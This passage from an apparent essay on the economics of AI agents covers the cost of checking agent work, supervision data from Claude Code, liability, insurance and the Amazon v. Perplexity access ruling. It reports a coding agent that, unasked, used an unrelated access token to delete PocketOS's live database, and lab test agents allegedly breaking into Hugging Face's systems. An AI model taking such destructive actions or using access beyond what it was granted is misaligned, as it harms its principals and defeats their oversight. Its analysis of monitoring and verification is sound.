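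But people no longer have to write these procedures. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 60.7% of the tasks with automatically optimised procedures, 56.4% with procedures people had selected, and 45.5% with none. Procedures that a model wrote without this optimisation did worse than none, at 42.9%. To optimise a procedure, a firm needs a way to tell which version works better, such as testing each one on past cases with known outcomes. A rival can therefore copy general rules for handling late orders fairly easily, but it will find it harder to get the cases that show whether those rules suit a particular set of customers.

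Operating records do best in the table, but being hard to imitate makes them less valuable than it seems. A competing carrier could never guess what "C:" means in the auditors' comments, but it has no reason to care, because its system has different quirks that its own auditors know. Most established firms have records suited to their own business. A firm gains an advantage only if its records lead to better decisions than its rivals' records do, perhaps because it has seen more kinds of failure or recorded how each one ended.

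A newcomer has no records, but it may be able to afford to build them. Suppose the wholesaler supplies 400 shops, each with three unusual restrictions, and a rival wins all 400 as customers. The rival learns half of the 1,200 restrictions by asking and the other half through failed deliveries, which cost it £90 each, or £54,000 in total. A well-funded company could afford that, but the 600 failed deliveries would also annoy its new customers.

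Shops could make it much easier for a new supplier to learn their restrictions. Each shop knows its own, and if it has a purchasing agent, the agent could send the supplier a complete list in seconds. The supplier would find it harder to learn what the wholesaler knows about shops in general, such as which kinds of shop stop ordering after a second late delivery, because no single shop has that information.

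### How rivals could catch up

Agents make it easier to rebuild a process from a disorganised archive. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can build a customer service agent from a simulated company's files. One invented airline's files contained 21 relevant rules spread across more than 10,000 documents and chats, along with outdated drafts. A firm that once needed consultants to make sense of such an archive can now try using an agent.

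This mainly helps established firms that have decades of records but outdated software. Catalini and colleagues expect it to narrow the gap between these firms and younger companies that were digital from the start. The wholesaler could gain if its main competitor is a newer company with better software, but lose if that competitor is an older firm with a bigger archive.

In the benchmark's 15,571 test conversations, most failures occurred even though the customer service agent already had the rule it needed. The agent might, for example, fail to ask the customer for a decisive detail or leave the ticket in the wrong state. An agent that often ignores its rules benefits less from better ones, so excellent records may give their owner only a small lead for now. That lead could grow as agents get better at following instructions.

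Every model also had severe failures where the company's policy had undocumented gaps. An employee who knows what the firm usually does can fill such gaps, which again raises the question of whether experts should write down everything they know.

Catalini and colleagues call the experts' predicament the "Codifier's Curse". When experts correct an agent or explain a decision, they produce the material that helps the next agent manage without them. In their model, the stock of knowledge available for automation grows partly through research and partly by an amount

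β × T

where T is the time experts spend on judgements that nobody has yet reduced to a measure, and β is the share of those judgements that the firm's systems capture. Suppose the wholesaler's dispatcher makes 20 difficult decisions a week and the system records the reasons for 60% of them. In a 50-week year it collects 600 worked examples, and the firm depends less on the dispatcher with each one.

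If an expert refuses to explain what they know, another with similar knowledge may accept payment to do so, and the first then loses both the money and the scarcity. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly for themselves and the group ends up worse off. The argument works best for knowledge that many people share. A general model may learn how to negotiate with carriers from any of a thousand dispatchers, but only one or two of them know why a particular shop stopped ordering in 2023.

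For the firm, the curse has two opposite effects. Written knowledge stays when the dispatcher leaves, so the firm can keep more of what it earns. But a rival that once had to hire the dispatcher to get that knowledge could now also get it from a copied file. Catalini and colleagues don't test these effects with data. The damaged-parcel audits are an early example of the first effect, since two people's recorded work became a program that runs without them. Human auditors still review every case, but Zha and colleagues expect easier cases to skip this review as accuracy improves. They also report, on preliminary evidence, that a language model can refine the rules as well as people did, for $5 to $10 a round instead of about 70 hours of experts' time.

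Company records are also for sale. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, citing Forbes, reports that startups that are closing down have sold their internal messages as AI training data for as much as hundreds of thousands of dollars. Under Amit and Schoemaker's definition, a strategic asset must be difficult to trade. A healthy firm has good reasons not to sell its archive, but a model trained on enough archives from failed firms may learn many of the exceptions common in its industry.

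A firm may not keep exclusive control of what its agent learns. In Klein and Wieczorek's account, the specialised agent often belongs to an outside company that sells it to many customers. If that company serves both the wholesaler and its rival, it could use the wholesaler's records of exceptions to improve the rival's service, unless the contract forbids this. The records would then be a strategic asset for the supplier rather than the wholesaler. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their theory on a large sample of firms.

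### Evidence from firms

Investors seem to believe data matters. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites research in which the shares of companies highly exposed to AI outperformed those of less exposed companies by about 5% after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the effect was stronger for companies with data assets. The paper's own analysis of the release finds similar results. But share prices reflect what investors expected at the time, which may have been wrong.

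*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) found that over 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on either employment or productivity in the previous three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) found that firms using AI more broadly also performed better. But successful firms can afford to try more things, so their success may explain their broader use of AI.

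*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures American public companies' investment in AI by their share of AI-skilled workers. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) reports that a company whose share grew one standard deviation faster, a sizeable but not extreme difference, had 7.5 percentage points more productivity growth from 2018 to 2024, or about one point a year.

Babina and colleagues trace the productivity gains to "organization capital", their term for durable, firm-specific knowledge built into a firm's systems, processes and data. They used workers' job descriptions to identify which jobs create it, and found that 58% of AI jobs did, compared with 31% of other jobs. The gains came from the AI jobs that create organization capital. This supports the view that AI raises productivity through what a firm knows about its own work.

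The study doesn't show that the payoff lasts or that rivals can't match it. It measures productivity rather than an advantage over competitors, and its data end in 2024, before most firms had agents that could act on such knowledge. None of these studies compares firms that use the same agent but have different records, so the claim that records give a lasting advantage when firms use agents is still only a theory.

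One of the findings even favours Barney's side. Babina's summary, *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reports that the gains were especially strong at companies that began with less organization capital. Those companies may have had more room to improve, and faster growth doesn't mean they overtook anyone. But if AI most helps the firms with the least accumulated knowledge, it will tend to shrink the lead of firms that spent decades accumulating it.

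## Checking agents' work and answering for their mistakes

A firm can use its records to check whether an agent's work is right, even if those records give it no lead over its rivals. Without them, someone has to investigate every case from scratch, and the agent can produce cases much faster than a person can investigate them.

Catalini and colleagues, who described the Codifier's Curse, built their economic model around this imbalance. They expect the cost of having agents do work to keep falling quickly, but checking that work takes human time, which limits how far the cost of checking can fall. The gap between these two costs determines how much of the agents' output people can trust.

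### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model gives every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Knowledge here means public knowledge plus a company's private data. If computing power doubles every year and nothing else changes, the cost of automating a task falls to 1/32 of its starting level in five years. The cost of checking doesn't change, because its formula doesn't include computing power.

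A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the check itself takes an hour, because someone remains responsible for the result until the outcome is known.

An agent takes over a task when it costs less than a person would, and a firm checks the result only when the check fits its budget. These two conditions produce four zones, shown here with examples from the wholesaler.

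| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper** | Safe Industrial Zone: changing a delivery date to match the carrier's booking | Runaway Risk Zone: choosing credits that will keep customers loyal for years |
| **A person is cheaper** | Human Artisan Zone: unloading crates of glassware | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding whether to trust a new business partner |

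Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms still have good reason to use agents there, because they get the savings immediately and discover the errors later, if at all.

The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This can be misleading. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60 of a firm's 100 tasks and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 tasks are on both lists. The gap is zero, yet agents can do 20 tasks that nobody will check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they estimate the damage from the share of agents' work that people verify:

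undetected bad work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × volume of agent work

Alignment measures how closely agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. With 10,000 jobs, an alignment of 0.95 and 6,000 checks, 200 bad jobs go unnoticed. If agents do 100,000 jobs and the staff can still make only 6,000 checks, the share of jobs checked falls from 60% to 6% and the number of unnoticed bad jobs rises to 4,700. Catalini and colleagues also fear that there will be fewer good checkers as agents take over the junior work in which people learn to spot mistakes.

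The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions are severe. Agent work adds to the economy's output only if it is verified, so a correct translation that nobody checked adds nothing. The formula for checking can also contradict the paper's main prediction. In one extension, experts' pay rises faster than their speed, so the most experienced checkers cost the most per check. That helps explain why firms don't always hire them, but taken literally it also means that checking gets cheaper as experience declines.

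Its business advice depends less on these details. Catalini and colleagues argue that if everyone can get work done cheaply, profits will move to whoever has reliable data on outcomes, can check the work and will pay when it goes wrong. They call this last service "Liability-as-a-Service". A company offering it would sell a result with a promise of compensation, and compete on its capital and its knowledge of how often agents fail.

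### Why a firm may skip a worthwhile check

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has an agent prepare sales-tax returns for small shops. A correct return is worth $12, and each run of the agent costs $0.10. The agent gets 2% of the returns wrong. A wrong return is worth nothing and costs $400 in penalties and corrections if the firm files it. An accountant paid $50 an hour could catch every error by spending eight minutes on each return, which would cost $6.67 per return.

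Before the cost of errors or review, the average return is worth $11.66, which is 98% of $12 minus the $0.10. Without review, errors cost an average of $8 per return. Suppose the firm and its clients each bear half of that cost.

| | Gain to society per return | Gain to the firm per return |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $11.66 − $8.00 = $3.66 | $11.66 − $4.00 = $7.66 |
| Full review | $11.66 − $6.67 = $4.99 | $11.66 − $6.67 = $4.99 |

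The firm therefore skips the review, although society would be better off with it. Over 10,000 returns, the firm gains $26,700 by not checking, and its clients lose $40,000. It would review only if it bore more than about 83% of the cost of errors ($6.67 / $8).

Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen throughout the economy. A firm that checks carefully pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because others avoid harm and learn from its discoveries.

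If better agents brought the error rate below about 1.7%, full review would cost more than the errors it prevents, and skipping it would be right for society too. But better agents also tend to get bigger jobs, and if each error cost $800, the threshold would be half as high.

The firm can also review only some of the returns. Suppose its records show that 80% of the errors come from the 20% of clients who sell across state lines. Reviewing only those clients' returns costs an average of $1.33 per return and cuts the cost of errors from $8 to $1.60. Society then gains $8.73 per return and the firm earns $9.53, so both do better than under either option in the table. The firm has reason to do this without legal pressure, as long as it knows where its agent makes mistakes.

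### From approving steps to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data to examine how people supervise agents. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. The sample covers many industries, but Anthropic could examine each call only in isolation. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The company could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of them involved programming.

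Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth stayed smooth when new models came out, which suggests that users were also growing more confident or assigning harder work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday.

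Supervision also varied with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Both changes make sense if people are replacing one kind of supervision with another. New users who approve every file edit can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the edits run, watch the results and step in when the agent goes wrong. Customers' own agents showed a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of the tool calls for the simplest work but only 67% for the most complex, where approving every step would take too long.

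The agent also starts some of these checks itself by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is reasonable, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean someone caught a mistake. Users supplied missing context or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed. The study doesn't measure how many errors people missed. The comparison between new and experienced users may also be misleading,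 since people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session.

About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% were irreversible. These figures are based on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

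The 0.8% is also a share of individual calls, not of jobs. A coding agent may make recoverable edits to a hundred files before it does one thing that nobody can undo. In the glassware example, only the email to the shop was clearly irreversible, but it was one of eight calls, or 12.5%. Software accounted for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review. Checking a contract written by an agent may take a lawyer as much work as writing one, so watching and interrupting may not suit lawyers as well as it suits programmers.

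All of this evidence comes from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people up to April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses another company's data to compare agents' working time with their users' output, but those data also come from Claude Code. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers cover a different product, but also mainly technical work.

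### A deletion that took nine seconds

Watching an agent works only if the supervisor has time to react. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. It used a single command, and the whole incident took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

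*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by itself, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account.

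In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's command took effect immediately. It also made the backups appear to be gone. Railway recovered the data from its own copies and has since extended the 48-hour delay to such commands.

PocketOS and its customers bore the disruption, and Railway's staff did the recovery work. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway says PocketOS got all its data back, so the lasting damage was probably the lost time. Tom's Hardware interprets the company's post as admitting some blame.

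The rest of the blame is hard to assign. PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it, Railway had issued it without making its powers clear, Cursor supplied the software that ran the command, and Anthropic trained the model that proposed it. As long as each of the four companies can point to another's mistake, whoever suffered the loss has to bear it.

Railway's remedy requires no extra checking. If the bookkeeping firm could undo a wrong return for $50 instead of $400, unreviewed errors would cost an average of $1 per return, and society would gain $10.66 without any review, more than twice as much as with full review. But somebody has to notice the error while it can still be undone. PocketOS noticed almost immediately because its service stopped, whereas a shop might not find out for a year that its tax return was wrong.

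### What courts have decided so far

Courts have been more willing to assign responsibility for what AI systems write than for what agents do. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and that they can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "the defendant's own statements", as Heaton reports in *You can't blame the AI* (2026).

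The ruling fits a wider pattern. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies. Heaton also cites the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company would then be responsible for an agent's false invoices, like those in Bottleneck Labs' trial, as it would be for an employee's. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has similarly refused to treat agents as independent actors.

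Responsibility is harder to assign for an AI agent's actions than for its statements, because several companies may have contributed to an action, as they did at PocketOS. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open" for agents that make purchases or deal with customers.

A California lawsuit may partly settle who answers for an agent's mistakes. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that when a lab's test agents break into another company's systems, the victim pays for the cleanup. But the case concerns a developer's responsibility for its own tests, so it may do little to settle who pays when a wholesaler rents an agent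 that books forty trucks by mistake.

Full liability would lead the bookkeeping firm to switch to reviewing returns, because its gain per return without review would fall from $7.66 to $3.66. But the firm would pay only if clients discovered the error, traced it to the firm and thought a $400 claim worth pursuing. If only three errors in four led to successful claims, the firm would bear 75% of the cost, which is below the 83% at which full review pays.

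### What insurers will cover

Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default. Insurers have started to exclude those losses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses from Verisk, a company that writes policy wording for American insurers. The clauses exclude injury, property damage or both from general liability cover when the harm arises from generative AI. More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them, though nobody yet knows how many will.

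Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code, as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent's tool call starts as text written by a model, so an insurer could argue that Verisk's exclusions apply to a wrongly booked truck as well as to a libellous advertisement. The policyholder could reply that the loss came from a badly set permission in ordinary software. No leading case has interpreted these exclusions.

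A deleted database may not count as property damage, so a firm in PocketOS's position would more likely turn to its cyber or professional liability insurance. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for some professional liability policies. Insurers wrote cyber policies with human attackers in mind. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, partly because it is unclear whether an autonomous system fits the definition of an attacker. The PocketOS agent was the company's own tool and used a valid token.

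Lawsuits have so far been a poor guide to the size of the risk. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which AI-related cases rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. But most of the litigation has been about issues like copyright, privacy and discrimination, so an insurer can't use it to estimate how often a purchasing agent orders the wrong goods.

Some insurers see this uncertainty as an opportunity. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. The policy covers a business's own losses and claims against it when, for example, an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output (Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*).

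Written permissions help a firm to recover losses as well as prevent them, because a firm claiming that an agent exceeded its scope has to show what the scope was. The wholesaler can do this if it has written down the agent's £200 limit on transport. If a clerk told the agent only to "sort out the late order", the firm and the insurer may disagree about whether a £600 truck was unauthorised or just a bad decision.

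Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check. If the bookkeeping firm bears all the costs of its errors but pays the same premium whether or not it reviews returns, it saves $6.67 on each return by skipping the review. The insurer needs to know which firms check their agents' work and charge them less. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is close to what Catalini and colleagues predicted, but the plan is not yet evidence that the business works.

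### When software can do the checking

Checking is limited by human time only where people have to do it. A program can test in milliseconds whether a delivery time is before noon, and a proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof of any length. If an automated test costs $0.05 per tax return and catches 70% of the errors, society's gain rises to $9.21 and the firm's to $10.41, so the firm will want the test even if it bears only half of each loss. The remaining errors cost an average of $2.40 per return, too little to justify adding a full human review.

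Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, is much easier to check than to do. But they count any check that software can perform as "execution", which leaves only the hard checks under verification. Their claim that verification stays scarce is therefore partly true by definition. The share of its own checks that software can take over matters more to a business, and that share can grow.

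A test covers only what somebody thought to specify. A proof checker can establish that a program never books a delivery after noon, but not that noon is still the shop's cutoff. Even in software, where tests are most common, people find expensive mistakes. One engineer told Fortune (2026) that a piece of AI-written code would have taken down the company's live database if released. Another said the savings from having cheaper staff write code with AI disappeared when a senior engineer had to repair it. These are anecdotes, but they show how unchecked work can move costs from one budget to another.

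Tests written in advance also miss new situations. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) argue in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that an agent that passed every test could still fail because its surroundings change. They propose two layers of monitoring. The first flags inputs that differ from the system's training data, and the second shows the operator how the system reached its output, so the operator can decide whether to step in.

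This would direct people's attention to unusual cases, much as the bookkeeping firm's records direct it to clients who sell across state lines. The framework is conceptual. A detector that flags too much would waste the time it was meant to save. It could also miss a routine command used in the wrong place, such as one that deletes a storage volume, because the form of the command doesn't show that a business depends on the data.

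### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Firms can also have a second AI system check the first, including on questions of judgement that no fixed test covers. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because two systems with similar training are likely to miss the same errors. Their model represents this with a penalty that makes agents drift from people's intentions much faster when AI does the checking. They assume the penalty is large but don't measure it.

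In the bookkeeping example, suppose an AI checker costs $0.10 per return. If it made its mistakes independently of the first agent and missed 10% of errors, 0.2% of returns would go out with errors. If it shared the first agent's blind spots and missed 60% of errors, that share would rise to 1.2%.

| | Returns that go out wrong | Gain to society per return |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AI checker | 0.2% | $10.76 |
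| AI checker with shared blind spots | 1.2% | $6.76 |
| Full human review | 0% | $4.99 |

Even the poor checker does better than full human review here, because it is so much cheaper. Shared blind spots alone are therefore not enough reason to reject AI checking. They become dangerous when a firm doesn't know about them and relies on the checker for more serious work. If an error costs $2,000 and the firm believes that only 0.2% of returns go out wrong, it expects to lose $4 per return to errors and drops the human review. At the true rate of 1.2%, errors cost $24 per return, and each return makes society $12.44 worse off.

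The firm can discover this by having an accountant recheck a random sample of 1,000 returns. The accountant should find about two errors if the checker is independent and about 12 if it isn't, which is usually a large enough difference to show whether the checker is independent. The sample costs $6,670 however many returns the agent prepares. That is about seven cents per return for a firm with 100,000 returns a year and more than three dollars for a firm with 2,000.

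A firm that only needs to know its agents' error rate doesn't have to increase human checking in step with their output. But a sample of 1,000 cases will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in 100,000. For such rare disasters, the firm needs limits on what the agent can do, a way to undo its actions, or enough money to pay for the damage.

### Who gains from being able to check

The sampling costs favour large firms. So do the records that show which cases need review, because smaller rivals have seen fewer errors. This supports Catalini and colleagues' claim that outcome data becomes more valuable as agents do more of the work. The advantage is smaller where cheap tests exist, because rivals can run them too.

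Liability cover looks less promising for most firms. Capital is a generic asset in Teece's sense, and the wholesaler's competitors can buy a policy like Cowbell's just as it can. A firm that makes fewer errors should eventually pay a lower premium, but only if its insurer can verify its error rate.

The insurer may have more to gain. If it covers thousands of firms and sees the details of their claims, it will learn about rare failures that each firm experiences at most once. It can use this knowledge to decide which agents, permissions and checks it will insure. Its customers would find the same knowledge hard to reproduce from their own records.

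## Who controls an agent's access to accounts and platforms

An agent needs access to other companies' systems before it can do any work for its principal to check or insure. Four of the eight tool calls in the glassware example go to carriers' systems, which the wholesaler doesn't own. If every carrier refused to deal with software, the agent could still tell the clerk which truck to book, but the clerk would have to book it.

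An agent that can't log in, order or pay can only advise, however good its model is. A drafting system rarely has this problem, because a person takes its output wherever it needs to go. Only a retailer can accept an order on its own site, though many sources can supply a price comparison. In the iPhone app trial, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't get into the advertising accounts it needed, so it used paid testers instead. A better model would not necessarily have helped, because other companies controlled those accounts.

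### Permission, consent and programming interfaces

Suppose the clerk gives the agent the wholesaler's password for a carrier's booking site. The clerk's permission determines what the agent may do for the wholesaler, but it doesn't bind the carrier, whose terms may require a person to make every booking. The agent therefore also needs the carrier's consent.

The carrier might instead offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software connect to its systems. The carrier chooses what the API can do, so the API may provide delivery times but not accept bookings. The connection standards described earlier make an API easier to use, but they don't require anyone to offer one.

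An agent can have any of these without the others. A customer may give it permission to use a shop that bans agents. A carrier may let agents use its ordinary website without building an API. An agent's maker may have a developer contract for an API even though the clerk has never let the agent use the wholesaler's account.

The legal dispute is mostly about the first case, in which the user says yes and the platform says no.

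### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon, whose terms ban robots, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon had reportedly made the same request about a year earlier, and Perplexity had agreed before starting again. This time Perplexity called the demand "bullying".

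Perplexity also declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon sued that month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon had a useful precedent from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that Facebook could shut out a company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it.

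On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agent out of Amazon accounts. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Eight days later the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

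On 4 August a three-judge panel threw the order out. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the panel had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. The answer depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer, where it requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
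2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return an instruction for navigating the page.
4. The browser follows the instruction and sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon with help from the assistant, which it called "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The March decision had depended on whether Amazon had authorised Perplexity. That question no longer mattered because, in the panel's view, Perplexity had not accessed Amazon. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

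The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case focused on authorisation and assumed that the company itself had accessed Facebook. The panel found a case about a browser extension more helpful. That extension collected data Facebook had already sent to users' computers. Comet's assistant does much more than the extension, but the company's servers did not connect to the platform's in either case.

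The judges also worried that if using an agent against Amazon's wishes counted as hacking, shoppers themselves might face criminal charges. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the panel did so here.

This reasoning follows the statute closely, but it makes the outcome depend on details most users never notice. Two agents could buy the same toaster through the same account, and only the company that runs its agent on its own servers might be liable. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a related objection from the Software & Information Industry Association, which argued that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant.

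### What the ruling leaves open

Passages quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explicitly limit the Ninth Circuit's decision to "access" under the anti-hacking law on the facts before the court, so it did not give agents a right to shop at Amazon. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Those terms could be a serious obstacle. In 2022 a company called hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not hacking. But the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Ropes & Gray list breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here a computer system) as claims that platforms can still bring against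 the makers of agents.

Customers may also face legal risk. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users, since the court said they are the ones accessing the site. Suing shoppers could drive them away, so closing their accounts is probably the more realistic threat.

The ruling also may not protect agents that run in the cloud. Visits from OpenAI's Dots, for example, need not come from the user's machine. Ropes & Gray warns that the result might differ if an agent contacts a platform's servers directly.

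When an agent acts on its own initiative, it is less natural to say that its user is accessing the platform. That description fits a user who tells Comet to find a toaster on Amazon better than one whose agent decides overnight that the toaster is wearing out and orders a replacement. The panel relied partly on the assistant's need for a user's direction, but it didn't decide how much direction is enough.

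In August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then moved from hacking law to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the disputed statement concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, it could undermine the fact the August decision was based on.

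Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's agent, the previous evening. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the terms they had agreed to. The August ruling does not prevent this. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

### Three ways to divide control

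*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats control over an agent's access as a question about property. A shopper already has the right to search, order and pay through an account, but nobody has settled who decides whether the shopper must do so by hand or may use an agent.

Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have software exercise the holder's existing rights, and no others, in the holder's name. The holder can withdraw this authority at any time. A delegation right is narrower than a right to API access or data export because it covers only how someone uses an account. Zhang and Xu compare three ways of allocating it.

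- Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent for any reason.
- Under user control, the account holder may send an agent whether the platform likes it or not.
- Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets verifiable standards and may refuse one that doesn't. The standards cover matters such as the user's authorisation, records that others can audit, limits on traffic and the amount of data the agent collects.

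The case against platform control is what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a wholesaler and an agent's maker can spend $14 to adapt the agent to a carrier's booking site and save $24 of clerks' time, a net gain of $10. Once they have spent the money, the carrier can demand half of the savings and threaten to block the agent if they refuse. That would leave the wholesaler and the maker with $12, which is $2 less than they spent. If they foresee this, they won't invest, and the carrier will get nothing either.

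The threat matters because the $14 investment is useful only on that carrier's site. If the agent worked equally well with every carrier, the wholesaler would book elsewhere. The investment still pays off if the carrier takes less than $10, or about 42%.

Zhang and Xu calculate the shares with the Shapley value, a standard formula that pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. If only the user and the agent's maker could create anything without the third party, the platform would get

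platform's share = (value with all three − value without the platform's cooperation) / 3

If the total value is $24 and none of it can be produced without the platform's cooperation, the platform gets $8. The other two keep $16, which is enough for them to invest after all. Hold-up therefore reduces investment but does not always prevent it. If a workaround such as Comet could still deliver $18 of value against the platform's wishes, the platform's share would fall to $2. The Ninth Circuit made such workarounds more valuable by removing the threat of a hacking claim, at least for now, although it did not give anyone a right of entry.

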